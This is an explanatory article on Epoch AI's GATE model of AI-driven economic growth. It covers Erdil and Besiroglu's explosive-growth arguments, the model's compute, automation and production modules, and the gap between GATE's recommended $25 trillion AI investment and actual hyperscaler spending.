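# Epoch AI's economic modeling of whether massive AI investment is justified

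## Why might automating all human labor be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year?

The Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, simulates an economy in which artificial intelligence (AI) gradually takes over the work that people now do. The research institute Epoch AI released it on March 21, 2025. In the announcement, *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI asked whether AI will substantially speed up economic growth, how much investment it will attract and when, and how quickly automation will change labor markets. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that under the model's default settings, the world should have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, roughly a quarter of everything it produced. "Should" here means that this amount is part of the investment path that gives a representative household the most valuable consumption over time, as described in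 the technical paper, *GATE* (2025).

The model builds on Erdil and Besiroglu's (2023) argument, in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, that AI able to do the work of people could plausibly make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now.

### Epoch AI and Mechanize

Epoch AI is a nonprofit whose mission is to improve society's understanding of where AI is heading, as its director describes it in *What is Epoch?* (2025). It started in April 2022, and its early funding came from a $1.96 million grant from Open Philanthropy, according to its *2022 impact report*. Open Philanthropy also supported the 2023 growth paper. Grants and donations still supply most of Epoch AI's money, but it also has contracts with government agencies and AI companies such as Google, according to its *Support us*.

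Tamay Besiroglu, previously a researcher at MIT's Future Tech lab, was one of Epoch AI's seven founders and became its associate director, according to *Announcing Epoch*. Epoch AI listed Ege Erdil, then an undergraduate at Middle East Technical University in Turkey, as a technical advisor. He later started the GATE project.

On April 17, 2025, less than four weeks after GATE came out, Erdil, Besiroglu and a third Epoch researcher, Matthew Barnett, announced a startup called Mechanize. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Mechanize, Inc*, say it will build simulated workplaces, tests and training data from which AI systems can learn ordinary jobs, with "the full automation of the economy" as the goal. Its backers include the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, and Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered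 online*, reported for *Fortune* that the launch drew heavy criticism online. The three founders stand to profit if automating labor proves as valuable as they argue. But Erdil and Besiroglu had published the growth argument about a year and a half before they announced the company, and readers can check its assumptions and algebra.

### The wage bill

Gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, is about $110 trillion when GATE's simulations begin. Close to half of that is pay for work. Potlogea and Ho put labor compensation worldwide at around $50 trillion a year, and they expect AI to capture much of it under full automation, when AI can do every economically useful task that people now do. Barnett and colleagues give a higher figure of about $60 trillion, of which workers in the United States earn some $18 trillion.

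The wage bill is a natural first measure of the value of full automation because it records what employers already pay for the work. If a society could bring full automation forward by a year, it would gain a year of that work from machines, minus the cost of running them, so it could sensibly spend a great deal to speed it up. But the wage bill could overstate or understate what AI would earn. Plentiful AI labor would push down the price of an hour's work, so the owners of AI systems might collect far less than $50 trillion for the same jobs, while their customers gained the difference through lower prices. On the other hand, firms that could buy labor in any quantity would use it for more than the existing jobs and increase their output. The 2023 paper examines how large that increase would be.

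### Why labor holds growth back

Economists treat output as the result of a few broad inputs, chiefly labor and capital (machines, buildings, computers). An input is accumulable if people can get more of it by investing output in it, such as by using steel from one steelworks to build another. Capital is accumulable, but human labor is barely so, if at all, because a country can spend its income on more machines but can do little to make its population grow faster.

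Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all inputs combined, and economists usually treat it as the level of technology. Returns to scale are constant if doubling every input doubles output, and increasing if it more than doubles output. New ideas tend to make returns increasing, because a better engine design takes the same effort to discover whether one factory uses it or a thousand do.

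Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which gross world product exceeds 130% of its highest previous level. Because the comparison is with the previous peak, a rebound from a disaster doesn't count. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, a rate at which it doubles in about 23 years. At 30% a year, it would double in less than three years.

Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that most new technologies do not cause explosive growth. Electricity, cars and computers changed daily life, but income per person in rich countries kept growing at around 2% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu would not expect explosive growth from cheap fusion power either. They treat AI differently because labor is both the most important input to production and the one that investment cannot expand, and a machine that can do a worker's job removes that limit.

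### Ideas and inputs feeding each other

The first of their three arguments starts from a standard model in which growth comes from research. Output Y depends on technology A and on a stock K of everything that people can accumulate:

Y = A × K^β

The exponent β measures returns to scale on the accumulable inputs alone. Technology improves with research spending I, but each advance makes the next one harder:

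growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

A larger φ means that ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a smaller λ means that extra research money in any one year buys less. Growth then accelerates whenever

λ/φ + β > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose 2020 estimates for the whole US economy imply about 0.32. So β must exceed 0.68 for growth to accelerate on its own. While labor is human, β covers only capital and is roughly 0.3, capital's usual share of income, so λ/φ and β sum to only 0.62. Once AI can do the work, labor can be accumulated too. Doubling both factories and workers should double output, so β rises to about 1 and the sum to 1.32, above the threshold of 1.

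Beyond this threshold, each increase in output pays for more machines, AI workers and research, which then raise output by a larger percentage than before. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and in theory it makes output infinite by a finite date. No real economy can do that, so growth would presumably keep accelerating until something other than labor ran short.

History offers some support for this theory. For most of the past, more food led to more people, so labor could in a sense be accumulated, and growth did speed up over the millennia. In the twentieth century, richer families stopped having more children, and world growth stopped accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that the data on early economies are poor and that institutions and culture also matter, but they regard these as corrections to the basic picture.

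### Growth from a larger workforce alone

Their second argument drops new ideas altogether. Technology stays fixed, returns to scale are constant, and output depends on workers L, human or artificial, and capital K:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

The paper's figures are for the United States in 2019, when output was $20 trillion, the capital stock was $70 trillion and the workforce was about 180 million. Suppose that Americans invest 20% of output, or $4 trillion in the first year, and that capital doesn't wear out.

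If only people can work, the whole $4 trillion goes into capital. The capital stock rises by 5.7%, and because its exponent is 0.3, output rises by only 1.7%. The next year's gain is smaller because the same workers are spread across more machines. After ten years, output reaches about $23 trillion.

Now suppose that investors can also buy AI workers, at a cost of c dollars each. In the long run they do best to put 70% of their money into AI workers and 30% into capital, and with s as the share of output invested, growth settles at

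g ≈ 1,262 × s × c^(−0.7)

where 1,262 follows from the US figures above. With s = 0.2 and c = $15,000, g comes to 0.30, or 30% a year. At that pace $20 trillion becomes about $276 trillion in ten years. Nobody has invented anything in the meantime. The whole difference comes from being able to buy labor.

The $15,000 cost of an AI worker is based on an estimate of the brain's computing power. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, made a best guess that matching a human brain takes about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, or 3 × 10^22 a year. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that a dollar's worth of AI hardware supplied about 2 × 10^18 operations a year, and dividing the first figure by the second gives $15,000. At the upper estimate they consider, 10^16 operations per second, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the same formula gives growth of only 6% a year. Industrial robots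 cost on the order of $100,000 each, and adding one to every AI worker would also reduce growth, to about 7%. With wear and tear of 30% a year, people would have to invest 40% of output to keep growth explosive, an investment rate that some East Asian countries have reached.

Falling hardware prices have the opposite effect. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a halving time of about two and a half years. At that rate, a tenfold gap in computing cost closes in a little over eight years, and better software could close it sooner. They present the calculation as a toy model and do not strongly endorse its conclusion, but it does identify the most important quantity, the cost of an artificial worker.

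Much of the money would have to go into building more computers. At $15,000 each, the first year's $4 trillion would pay for about 267 million AI workers in the United States alone, but Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the computing hardware in the world at the time could have run at most 100 million.

### A one-off jump from rapid automation

The third argument allows that AI may never learn to do everything. Economists distinguish a growth effect, which is a lasting rise in the growth rate, from a level effect, which is a one-time rise in output. A large and fast enough level effect would still push growth above 30% a year until output reached its new level.

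How large the step is depends on how well plenty of one task makes up for scarcity of another. The substitution parameter, ρ (rho), measures this. When it is below zero, tasks need each other, and the further below zero it lies, the more the scarce ones hold back the total. Suppose AI makes all tasks practically free except for a fraction f, and the people whose jobs it takes move into the tasks that remain. Output then rises by a factor of

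f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

Suppose 10% of tasks resist automation (f = 10%) and ρ, which measures how well capital substitutes for labor, is −2, a pessimistic value compared with most estimates. All workers move into the remaining tenth of tasks, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much labor. The abundance of everything else multiplies that gain by about 3.2, so output grows 32-fold, or 41% a year if the change takes ten years. If a quarter of tasks resist automation, output grows only eightfold, and this would have to happen in less than eight years to count as explosive growth.

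This argument depends heavily on the phrase "practically free." If AI supplied only nine times as much input to each task as people do now, output could rise tenfold at most, even with every task automated. The rise could also take many decades, in which case growth in any single year would be unremarkable. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the weakest of their arguments and advise against relying on it if the first two fail.

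### How confident Erdil and Besiroglu are

They weigh these arguments against nine objections, from regulation to shortages of land and energy. In the July 2024 revision of the paper, they rate explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" if AI can do most or all human tasks, which on their scale means a probability of 33% to 66%. They call any estimate below 20% unreasonably low.

They also estimate about a 50% chance that widespread automation and explosive growth will both arrive this century. Together, the two estimates imply that they think such AI is quite likely by 2100. Even if the chance of explosive growth given such AI is 66%, the top of their range, the probability of the AI itself would have to be about 76%. A reader who doubts that full automation is coming can accept the whole growth argument and still think it much less likely that both will happen.

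Their confidence barely changed between 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, the plain-language summary that introduced the original paper, gives the same "about even" odds in its main findings and "perhaps slightly better than even" near the end. Those two phrases differ from each other at least as much as the summary differs from the revision on this point.

### Ordinary work or research?

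Erdil and Barnett argued in 2025 that if AI workers become cheap, most of their value will come from automating work across the economy rather than from research and development (Epoch AI, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*). The heads of the leading AI companies, among them Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, have tended to stress scientific research.

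Erdil and Barnett begin with growth accounting. Output per hour of work in the United States has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1988. Official statistics attribute 0.2 percentage points of this to research and development (R&D) by private firms, and Erdil and Barnett estimate that public research contributes about as much again, bringing the total for R&D to roughly a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving each worker more capital, and much of the remainder from better management, learning on the job and the spread of know-how. By their figures, 1% more labor raises US output by about 0.6%, some five times the effect of 1% more R&D, and the country spends about 20 times as much on all labor as on research labor. They conclude that automating whatever the economy now spends the most on would create the most value.

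This fits awkwardly with part of the 2023 argument. The 0.32 in the condition for accelerating growth comes from Bloom and colleagues, who assume that research drives all growth in TFP, an assumption Erdil and Barnett call unsupported. Returns to scale could still be increasing if productivity rises through learning and diffusion as the economy expands, as they expect. But the 0.68 threshold then loses its empirical support, and the case for acceleration becomes more a matter of judgment than the formula suggests. The argument that relies only on a larger workforce is unaffected, because it doesn't require new ideas.

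Erdil and Barnett also predict that by the time AI can do all of a researcher's job, it will already be able to do most other jobs, because they think research takes much more than abstract reasoning. They judged that only six of the 14 tasks an occupational survey lists for medical scientists need reasoning alone, and only one of the five most important. They made these classifications themselves, with the AI systems of early 2025 in mind, and the forecast is less certain than the accounting. Even if AI transforms research first, ordinary work could still be the larger source of value.

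The same claim about ordinary work underlies Mechanize's business, and it bears on who would pay for the computers. Much of the benefit of a discovery goes to firms other than the one that made it, so a company that rents out AI researchers can charge for only part of what they are worth to society. Ordinary work such as accounting mostly benefits the employer who needs it done, so that employer has a reason to pay for it.

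## How does the GATE model work?

In Erdil and Besiroglu's toy calculation, investors bought AI workers at a fixed price. GATE replaces that price with a chain of steps. Investment pays for computing power, people use it to train and run AI systems, those systems do part of the world's work, and the extra output pays for more computing power. The steps fall into three modules: AI development, automation and production. Epoch AI's documentation lists a default value for every parameter, which users can change in an online version of the model.

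In each simulated year, an imagined decision-maker called the social planner divides the world's output among consumption, conventional capital (such as factories), AI chips, research on better chips, and research on better software.

### Buying computing power

At the start of 2025, a dollar of AI hardware supplies about 10^18 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of computing) a year. This figure is based on Nvidia's H100 chip, which costs about $40,000 and performs about 10^15 operations per second. The model multiplies physical computing power by a software efficiency factor, which starts at 1, to get effective compute. If better algorithms let the same chips achieve twice as much, effective compute doubles, just as it would if the planner had bought twice as many chips.

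The stock of effective compute, C, follows this rule:

yearly change in C = g × C − 0.30 × C + I × H × S

Here S is software efficiency, g is its growth rate, H is the number of operations a year that a dollar of new hardware supplies, and I is investment in chips, net of the extra cost of expanding quickly. The first term is the gain from better software, which improves every chip already in use. The second is depreciation, with 30% of the chips wearing out each year. The last is the computing power of newly bought chips. Better chip designs affect only this last term, because they don't improve hardware that is already running. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model, considered this difference between hardware and software critical to the economics of AI, and knew of no earlier work that had included it. Under the default settings, software initially adds 70% a year and wear removes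 30%, so effective compute would grow by about 40% in the first year even if nobody bought a new chip.

The depreciation rate for computing hardware comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, whose 18,688 graphics chips lasted an average of about 2.8 years before failing. Conventional capital in the model loses only 6.5% of its value a year.

Buying chips in a hurry is expensive, because chip factories and the machines inside them take years to build. If x is the number of chips added in a year as a share of the existing stock, the default settings make their cost, relative to the normal price,

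((2x + 1)^4 − 1) / 8x

Adding 10% to the stock of chips costs about 1.3 times the normal price. Adding 30%, just enough to replace the chips that wear out, costs 2.3 times the normal price. Adding as many chips as already exist costs ten times the normal price, so 90 cents of each dollar pays for expanding quickly. The 2 in the formula is a timescale in years, chosen because 635 chip factory projects between 1990 and 2020 took around two years from construction to production. There is less evidence for the exponent of 4. Economists commonly use an exponent of 2 for ordinary capital, and Epoch AI judged that chips should be substantially harder to scale up.

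The model also caps computing power at 2 × 10^38 operations a year, a physical limit set by the heat that computers give off. This is about 20 billion times the computing power initially available for running AI, so the cap matters only late in the simulation, if at all.

### Buying better chips and software

A dollar can go to research instead. Hardware and software efficiency both improve according to an equation like the one in Erdil and Besiroglu's argument about ideas. For software it is

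g = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

where R is research spending and θ is a constant that matches the model to recent progress. The default value of λ is 0.14, so ten times as much spending speeds up progress by only 38%. This number is the product of two estimates. Research on the chess program Stockfish suggested an exponent of about 0.4 for researchers' labor, and the model's builders multiplied it by 0.35 because extra money partly raises the price of research instead of buying more of it.

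| Default setting | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Initial growth in efficiency | 27.5% a year | 70% a year |
| Initial research spending | $100 billion a year | $5 billion a year |
| Returns to research (λ/φ) | 5.2 | 1.25 |
| Highest possible efficiency, relative to 2025 | 100,000 times | 10,000 times |

The returns to research measure how much efficiency grows for each 1% of growth in research effort. Progress can be self-reinforcing if the returns are above 1, but if they are below 1 it slows down even as investment rises. Epoch AI cites estimates for software that range from about 0.5 to 5, and its documentation lists the returns to research among the settings that matter most for the model's results.

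Efficiency cannot rise forever, so the model multiplies each growth rate by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 as efficiency approaches its ceiling. The factor is calculated on a logarithmic scale. With the software ceiling at 10,000 times 2025 efficiency, software that is 100 times as efficient as in 2025 is halfway there in powers of ten, so it improves at half the speed it otherwise would. The hardware ceiling is based on estimates of how little energy a conventional chip could use. The software ceiling is much more of a guess, and Epoch AI considers anything from 100 to a trillion times 2025 efficiency plausible.

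### Is 70% a year too slow for software?

By default, GATE assumes software progress of 70% a year, or a doubling about every 16 months. An earlier estimate for language models was a doubling every eight months, but Epoch AI chose a slower rate because it expected progress toward automating all work to be slower than progress on narrow tests.

A newer estimate, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), is much higher. The paper combines the scores of 179 AI models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. It then compares models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA. Because the models in each generation shared a training method, the comparison shows how much capability rises with computing power alone. Attributing the remaining improvement at the frontier to better algorithms, the paper estimates that the computing power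 needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

At GATE's default growth rate of 70% a year, software efficiency increases 14-fold in five years and reaches the model's 10,000-fold ceiling in about 17. If efficiency instead grew sixfold every year, it would increase almost 7,800-fold in five years and reach the ceiling shortly afterward. Anyone who raises the growth rate therefore also has to reconsider the ceiling.

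The sixfold figure is uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no progress to a fiftyfold gain each year, mostly because results differ widely across the three LLaMA generations. LLaMA 3.1 implies about twentyfold, which they regard with some suspicion, while the earlier two imply fourfold and fivefold. Their tests also focus more on mathematics and reasoning, which are a small part of the world's work. Still, the lowest of the three central estimates is well above the default of 70% a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, based on a 2024 study, and the low end of that range is also above the default.

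GATE also leaves out a possible link between software progress and the size of training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the switch from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data used to train it. Both save more computing power in larger training runs, so some of the apparently steady progress may come from growing budgets for chips. In GATE, software efficiency depends on research spending and how far software has already advanced, and it is the same for training runs of every size.

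### Which tasks can AI do?

In the automation module, computing power is used for training and inference. Training uses computing power once to create an AI system, which can then be copied freely. Inference, which means running the system, uses computing power every time the system does a task. The planner decides how to split the available effective compute between the two.

GATE treats all training as a single run that never stops, so each year's training compute adds to a running total. Companies don't train AI this way, but training budgets have grown so quickly that the most recent additions make up most of the total anyway.

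The share of tasks that AI can do depends on the effective compute used to train it. The share starts at about 10%, a value chosen to match how much the world already spends on computing, and stays there until training reaches a threshold. Above the threshold, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of percentage points, until AI can do every task. By default, full automation requires 10^36.5 operations, a rough central figure from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 study, which estimated the requirements for transformative AI from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. The range that Epoch AI considers includes values from 10^33 to 10^41.

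The "FLOP gap" is the distance, in powers of ten, between the threshold and full automation. With a small gap, AI does little for a long time and then takes over most work quickly, while a large gap makes automation more gradual. Epoch AI sets the gap at 55% of the distance between the largest training run at the start of 2025, about 5 × 10^25 operations, and full automation. This makes the gap nearly six powers of ten and puts the threshold at around 10^30.5 operations. Each tenfold increase beyond the threshold automates another 15% of tasks. Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence for this setting is weak, although it is another of the settings that most affect the results.

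An AI system can also do more if it has more computing power while it runs, for example by reasoning for longer or by trying several answers and picking the best. The model expresses this as

capability = training compute × (extra running compute)^(1/2)

In GATE, a system trained with 10^30 operations and run with 100 times the usual computing power is as capable as one trained with 10^31. By default, extra computing power stops helping at 100,000 times the usual amount, which makes a system as capable as one with about 316 times as much training. With this extra computing power, automation starts to spread once the largest training run is roughly 230 times its 2025 size, and it reaches every task at about 200 million times the 2025 size.

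The system can do a task that calls for ten times as much training as it has had, but running it on that task costs 100 times as much. This extra cost shrinks with more training and eventually disappears. The planner can automate a task early at a high running cost, or spend more on training first and automate it later. Golub asked for a fuller justification of this trade-off. Companies generally charge the most for each piece of text from their largest models, so it isn't obvious that a bigger model makes a task cheaper. It would if larger models solved problems in fewer steps, but he wanted that assumption stated explicitly.

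The GATE model does not specify what each task is. It places physical and mental work on the same scale of difficulty and leaves out the robots that physical work would need. It also does not include new kinds of work that might appear as AI takes over the old ones.

### Digital workers

The model uses the computing power left over from training to run "digital workers," each of which does as much of a task as one person would. The computing power a digital worker needs depends on the task. The easiest tasks need 10^15 operations a year, roughly what early programs for recognizing printed characters used. The hardest need 10^24, which is Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain multiplied by between 10 and 100, on the grounds that the brain is very efficient.

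At 2025 prices, excluding any extra cost of moving quickly, a dollar of chips could run 1,000 digital workers on the easiest task. A worker for a task of medium difficulty would need about $32 of chips, and one for the hardest task would need $1 million, far above the $15,000 in Erdil and Besiroglu's growth calculation. But if software reached its ceiling, a worker for the hardest task would need only $100 of chips, even without better hardware. Because efficiency improves so much in the model, a dollar spent on chips buys much more labor late in the transition than at the beginning.

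Golub was not sure that "accumulating" workers is the right description. People can switch AI systems on and off as needed, so he would say that algorithms and specialized machines build up over time instead. His point is mainly about terminology, since the computing stock in GATE is itself a kind of capital.

### Turning work into output

On tasks that AI can do, human and digital workers simply add up. On all other tasks, only people count. The model combines the amounts of work on individual tasks, T_i, into a single quantity of effective labor, T:

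T = (average of T_i^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

The substitution parameter ρ is −0.65 by default, so scarce tasks hold back the total. Effective labor then combines with capital K to produce output Y in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

Returns to scale are constant, and capital's exponent is close to its usual share of income. Users can add a fixed input such as land, but by default it has no effect.

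Suppose digital workers became unlimited on half of all tasks while capital stayed the same. Output could at most double if people could not change jobs, or rise about 3.1-fold if everyone moved to the tasks that AI could not do. With 90% of tasks automated, those limits rise to tenfold and about 45-fold. Because automating the last few tasks raises output so much, the planner has a strong reason to keep investing in training until AI can do them all.

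Epoch AI based its choice of ρ on Michael Knoblach and colleagues' survey of economic studies, which put the economy-wide long-run elasticity of substitution between 0.45 and 0.87. An elasticity σ corresponds to ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, so this range runs from −1.22 to −0.15 in terms of ρ. The average of those two values is −0.69, close to the default. However, the studies measured how easily businesses replace labor with capital, while ρ in GATE describes how well one task makes up for another. GATE also keeps ρ constant throughout the transition, although Golub expects the relationship between people and AI to change as AI improves.

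GATE holds total factor productivity, A, constant. AI can improve chips and AI software, but technology in the rest of the economy, such as drugs and engines, doesn't advance. The model therefore includes Erdil and Besiroglu's argument about a larger workforce but not their argument about ideas. Without AI, its economy would eventually grow only as fast as its population, at 0.25% a year. The builders kept A constant because, if AI also sped up research in general, output in the model could become infinite within a finite time, and searching for the best plan would make no sense.

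### How the planner chooses

The planner wants to make people's consumption over time as valuable as possible. The value of consuming an amount c in a given year is

u(c) = (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

and the planner adds this up across the population and over time, discounting the future by 5% a year. At that rate, well-being 20 years from now counts for about 37% as much as well-being today. The parameter η, usually known as relative risk aversion, is 1.45. It sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, another dollar is worth only about 37% as much as before, and when it rises tenfold, less than 4%.

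Both settings restrain investment. Spending on chips today leaves people with ordinary incomes less to spend, and most of the benefit goes to their much richer future selves. The planner still invests if the returns are high enough to make up for this.

Economists use a social planner to describe well-functioning markets as well as central governments. Golub points out that with a sufficiently complete set of markets, private investors would reach the same result as the planner, except where the benefits of research spread to people who did not pay for it.

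No formula gives the best plan, so a computer searches for it by gradient descent, a method that improves a guess in many small steps. The simulation moves forward one year at a time, and each year the planner sets how to divide output among its five uses and computing power between training and running AI. Since each set of shares must add up to 100%, this leaves five free numbers a year. The program starts with a guess for all of them, calculates the total value of consumption, and adjusts every number slightly in the direction that raises that total. It repeats this until further changes make almost no difference. The planner would run down the economy as the end of the simulation approached, so the program simulates about 160 years to plan 80. *GATE* uses direct formulas for some choices, such as how to spread people over the tasks that AI cannot do.

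This kind of search can settle on a plan that is good but not the best. The program guards against this by checking that a much simpler plan doesn't do better. Epoch AI still warns that some combinations of settings give unreliable results, and suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether a surprising result persists. The model is least reliable after full automation. The planner then stops training AI because there are no human tasks left to learn, whereas real companies might go on to build systems that can do things no person can.

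### Optional add-ons

By default, the planner knows from the start that AI will eventually be able to do every task and how much computing power this will take. Three add-ons relax the most optimistic assumptions, and each tends to make the planner more cautious or the economy grow more slowly.

One add-on makes the planner uncertain about how far automation can go. For example, the planner might see a 50% chance that AI will never do more than half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it will stop at 80%, and a 20% chance that it will do everything. Once AI passes the halfway point, the planner rules out the first possibility and raises the odds of the other two. Epoch AI's documentation splits the discarded 50% equally between them, which gives 55% and 45%. The model's published equations instead keep them in proportion, which gives 60% and 40%. Automation in the simulation always goes as far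 as the most optimistic possibility on the list, whatever odds the planner gives it. To simulate a world where AI never does more than 80% of tasks, a user has to make the planner certain of that limit.

Another add-on concerns workers who lose their tasks to AI. By default, they move immediately and at no cost to tasks that AI cannot yet do. With the add-on, they cannot move at all, so the remaining tasks limit output as much as possible. Real workers would fall somewhere in between, but GATE has no setting for that.

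The last add-on accounts for research whose benefits spread beyond the company that pays for it. When the planner estimates what research will achieve, the add-on divides research spending by a constant, 8 by default. Progress in GATE responds so weakly to spending that dividing it by 8 lowers the expected speed of progress by only about a quarter.

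## How much AI investment does GATE recommend, and why is the world investing so much less?

Under GATE's default settings, the planner invests 24% of gross world product in AI in 2025, the first year of the simulation. Potlogea and Ho put this at $25 trillion. Epoch AI's announcement three months earlier, *GATE*, put it at 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, and listed it among the model's unrealistic predictions. Much of the money comes out of investment in conventional capital. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts all private fixed investment in the United States, from houses to software, at about $5.4 trillion in 2025, or 18% of the country's output, which is a smaller share than GATE's planner would devote to AI alone.

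Potlogea and Ho also ran the model with two add-ons. They set the research wedge, which makes the planner underestimate what research will achieve, to 10. They also had the planner assume equal chances that automation would stop at 30% of tasks or reach all of them. With both changes, the planner invests about 15% of world output in the first year, or roughly $16 trillion. The uncertainty about automation accounts for nearly all of the reduction, because the wedge alone barely changes spending in 2025.

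### Why the planner spends before AI earns much

Automation in GATE doesn't begin to spread until training runs are far larger than in 2025, so the first trillions of dollars invested add little to output. The planner spends them to reach full automation sooner.

Potlogea and Ho refer readers to *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* by Sevilla and colleagues (2024) for a mathematical example, though that study is mainly about whether power, chips and data can keep up with growing training runs. The world's wage bill of about $50 trillion a year and the planner's discount rate of 5% are enough for a rough illustration. If full automation is 20 years away and AI will then do all the work those wages pay for at negligible cost, bringing it forward by one year adds an extra year of AI labor, worth $50 trillion when it comes and about $19 trillion today. If full automation is only ten years away,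 the extra year is worth about $31 trillion today.

GATE's planner would discount the gain further, because an extra dollar matters less to richer people. If consumption had doubled after ten years, the $31 trillion would shrink to about $11 trillion. But the wage bill leaves out the extra output from having many more workers, which could be worth far more than the existing jobs.

How much to invest now depends heavily on when the payoff comes, and in GATE it comes early. In the default run, world output is growing by 23% a year in 2027, a prediction that Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. If the planner knows that such growth is two years away, spending a quarter of output in 2025 makes sense. An investor who expects it in the 2040s has much less reason to invest that much now.

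### What companies actually spend

A few large technology companies do most of the world's spending on AI infrastructure. Wachter and Wachter collected capital spending figures for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle from company filings and forecasts. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* covers the same five companies, but defines capital spending the same way for all of them and includes new finance leases (long-term leases that work much like purchases). Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) leaves out Oracle and uses the companies' guidance from early 2026. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* charts a similar group. The investment bank Goldman Sachs has tried to estimate total AI investment, partly from trade data and equipment suppliers' profits.

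| Source | What it covers | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Four companies | $359 billion | About $650 billion |
| Wachter and Wachter | Five companies | $381 billion | $755 billion |
| Vanguard | Large cloud companies | $416 billion | $777 billion |
| Epoch AI | Five companies, with new finance leases | Nearly $500 billion | $770 billion, if the trend continued |
| Goldman Sachs | AI investment worldwide | – | About $1 trillion |

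The company totals include some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The same five companies already spent $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. The totals also omit smaller builders of data centers, but Wachter and Wachter estimate that five of these, including Elon Musk's xAI, added about $38 billion in 2025. These corrections are small compared with the gap between actual spending and GATE's recommendation. The planner's $25 trillion for 2025 is about 50 times the highest figure in the table for that year, and 25 times Goldman Sachs's worldwide estimate for 2026.

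Spending has nevertheless risen quickly. In March 2025, Epoch AI said that 10% of world output was about 50 times the world's investment in computing power at the time, which implies that investment was around 0.2% of output. Goldman Sachs's $1 trillion is about 0.9% of world output, although it may cover more kinds of spending. In the United States, investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of national output in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

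Analysts don't expect spending to keep doubling until it reaches GATE's level. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.09 trillion for the five companies in 2027, and the forecasts in Vanguard's chart stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year from then until 2030.

### What $25 trillion would buy

The gap in dollars greatly overstates the gap in chips, because expanding quickly is very expensive in GATE. Suppose the chips already in use at the start of 2025 were worth $1 trillion at normal prices. That is a high estimate, since the five companies spent only $531 billion on all capital over the previous three years. Even if the planner spent the whole $25 trillion on chips, by GATE's cost formula it would get chips normally worth about $1.4 trillion. The other $23.6 trillion would be the extra cost of getting them within a year. If the existing chips were worth only $200 billion, the same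 money would buy chips normally worth about $460 billion, which is close to what the five companies spent on all capital in 2025.

GATE's planner may be buying a few times as much computing power as the world did, or even a similar amount. Most of the $25 trillion is the extra cost of buying it quickly, and the size of that extra cost depends on the formula's exponent of 4, which Epoch AI chose largely by judgment.

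The formula also assumes that enough money can always buy more chips. Sevilla and colleagues expected electricity to be the first limit on larger training runs, followed by the capacity to manufacture chips. They thought a determined developer could get much more power by building new power stations, but only if it planned three to five years ahead. The technical paper, *GATE*, acknowledges that its expansion costs may not fully capture limits like these. A buyer with $25 trillion in 2025 might have been unable to spend a large part of it usefully that year.

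### Is the world underinvesting, or is the model wrong?

The gap could mean either that the world is investing far too little or that investors know something the model leaves out. Potlogea and Ho write that if GATE is even close to right, current spending is too cautious, contrary to frequent talk of a bubble.

Potlogea and Ho list several possible explanations without choosing between them:

- AI companies may expect to keep only a small part of the benefits they create.
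- Investors may be unsure how far automation will go, or what it will cost to automate physical work that needs robots.
- They may fear that governments will restrict the use of AI or heavily tax unusually high profits.
- They may dislike bets whose odds they can't estimate, assume that the future will resemble the past, or follow what other investors do.
- GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

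Potlogea and Ho say they can't identify the main cause. They conclude only that the simulations should move people somewhat toward thinking current investment is too low, and that people should weigh this against the harm AI development could do.

Uncertainty probably explains more of the gap than the test suggests, because the test includes so little of it. Even in the pessimistic case, the share of tasks that AI can do triples from 10% to 30%. The planner also knows how much computing power each further task will take, and is uncertain only about whether progress will stop. Real investors are uncertain about both. Even Epoch AI's own range for the training compute needed for full automation spans at least a factor of 100 million.

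Investors are also likely to divide a thousandfold expansion into tenfold steps and check the returns after each one, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. If the investment turns out to be a waste, this costs far less than building everything at once. In Potlogea and Ho's test, the planner has less to gain from small early steps, because it learns nothing about which case is true until AI reaches 30% of tasks.

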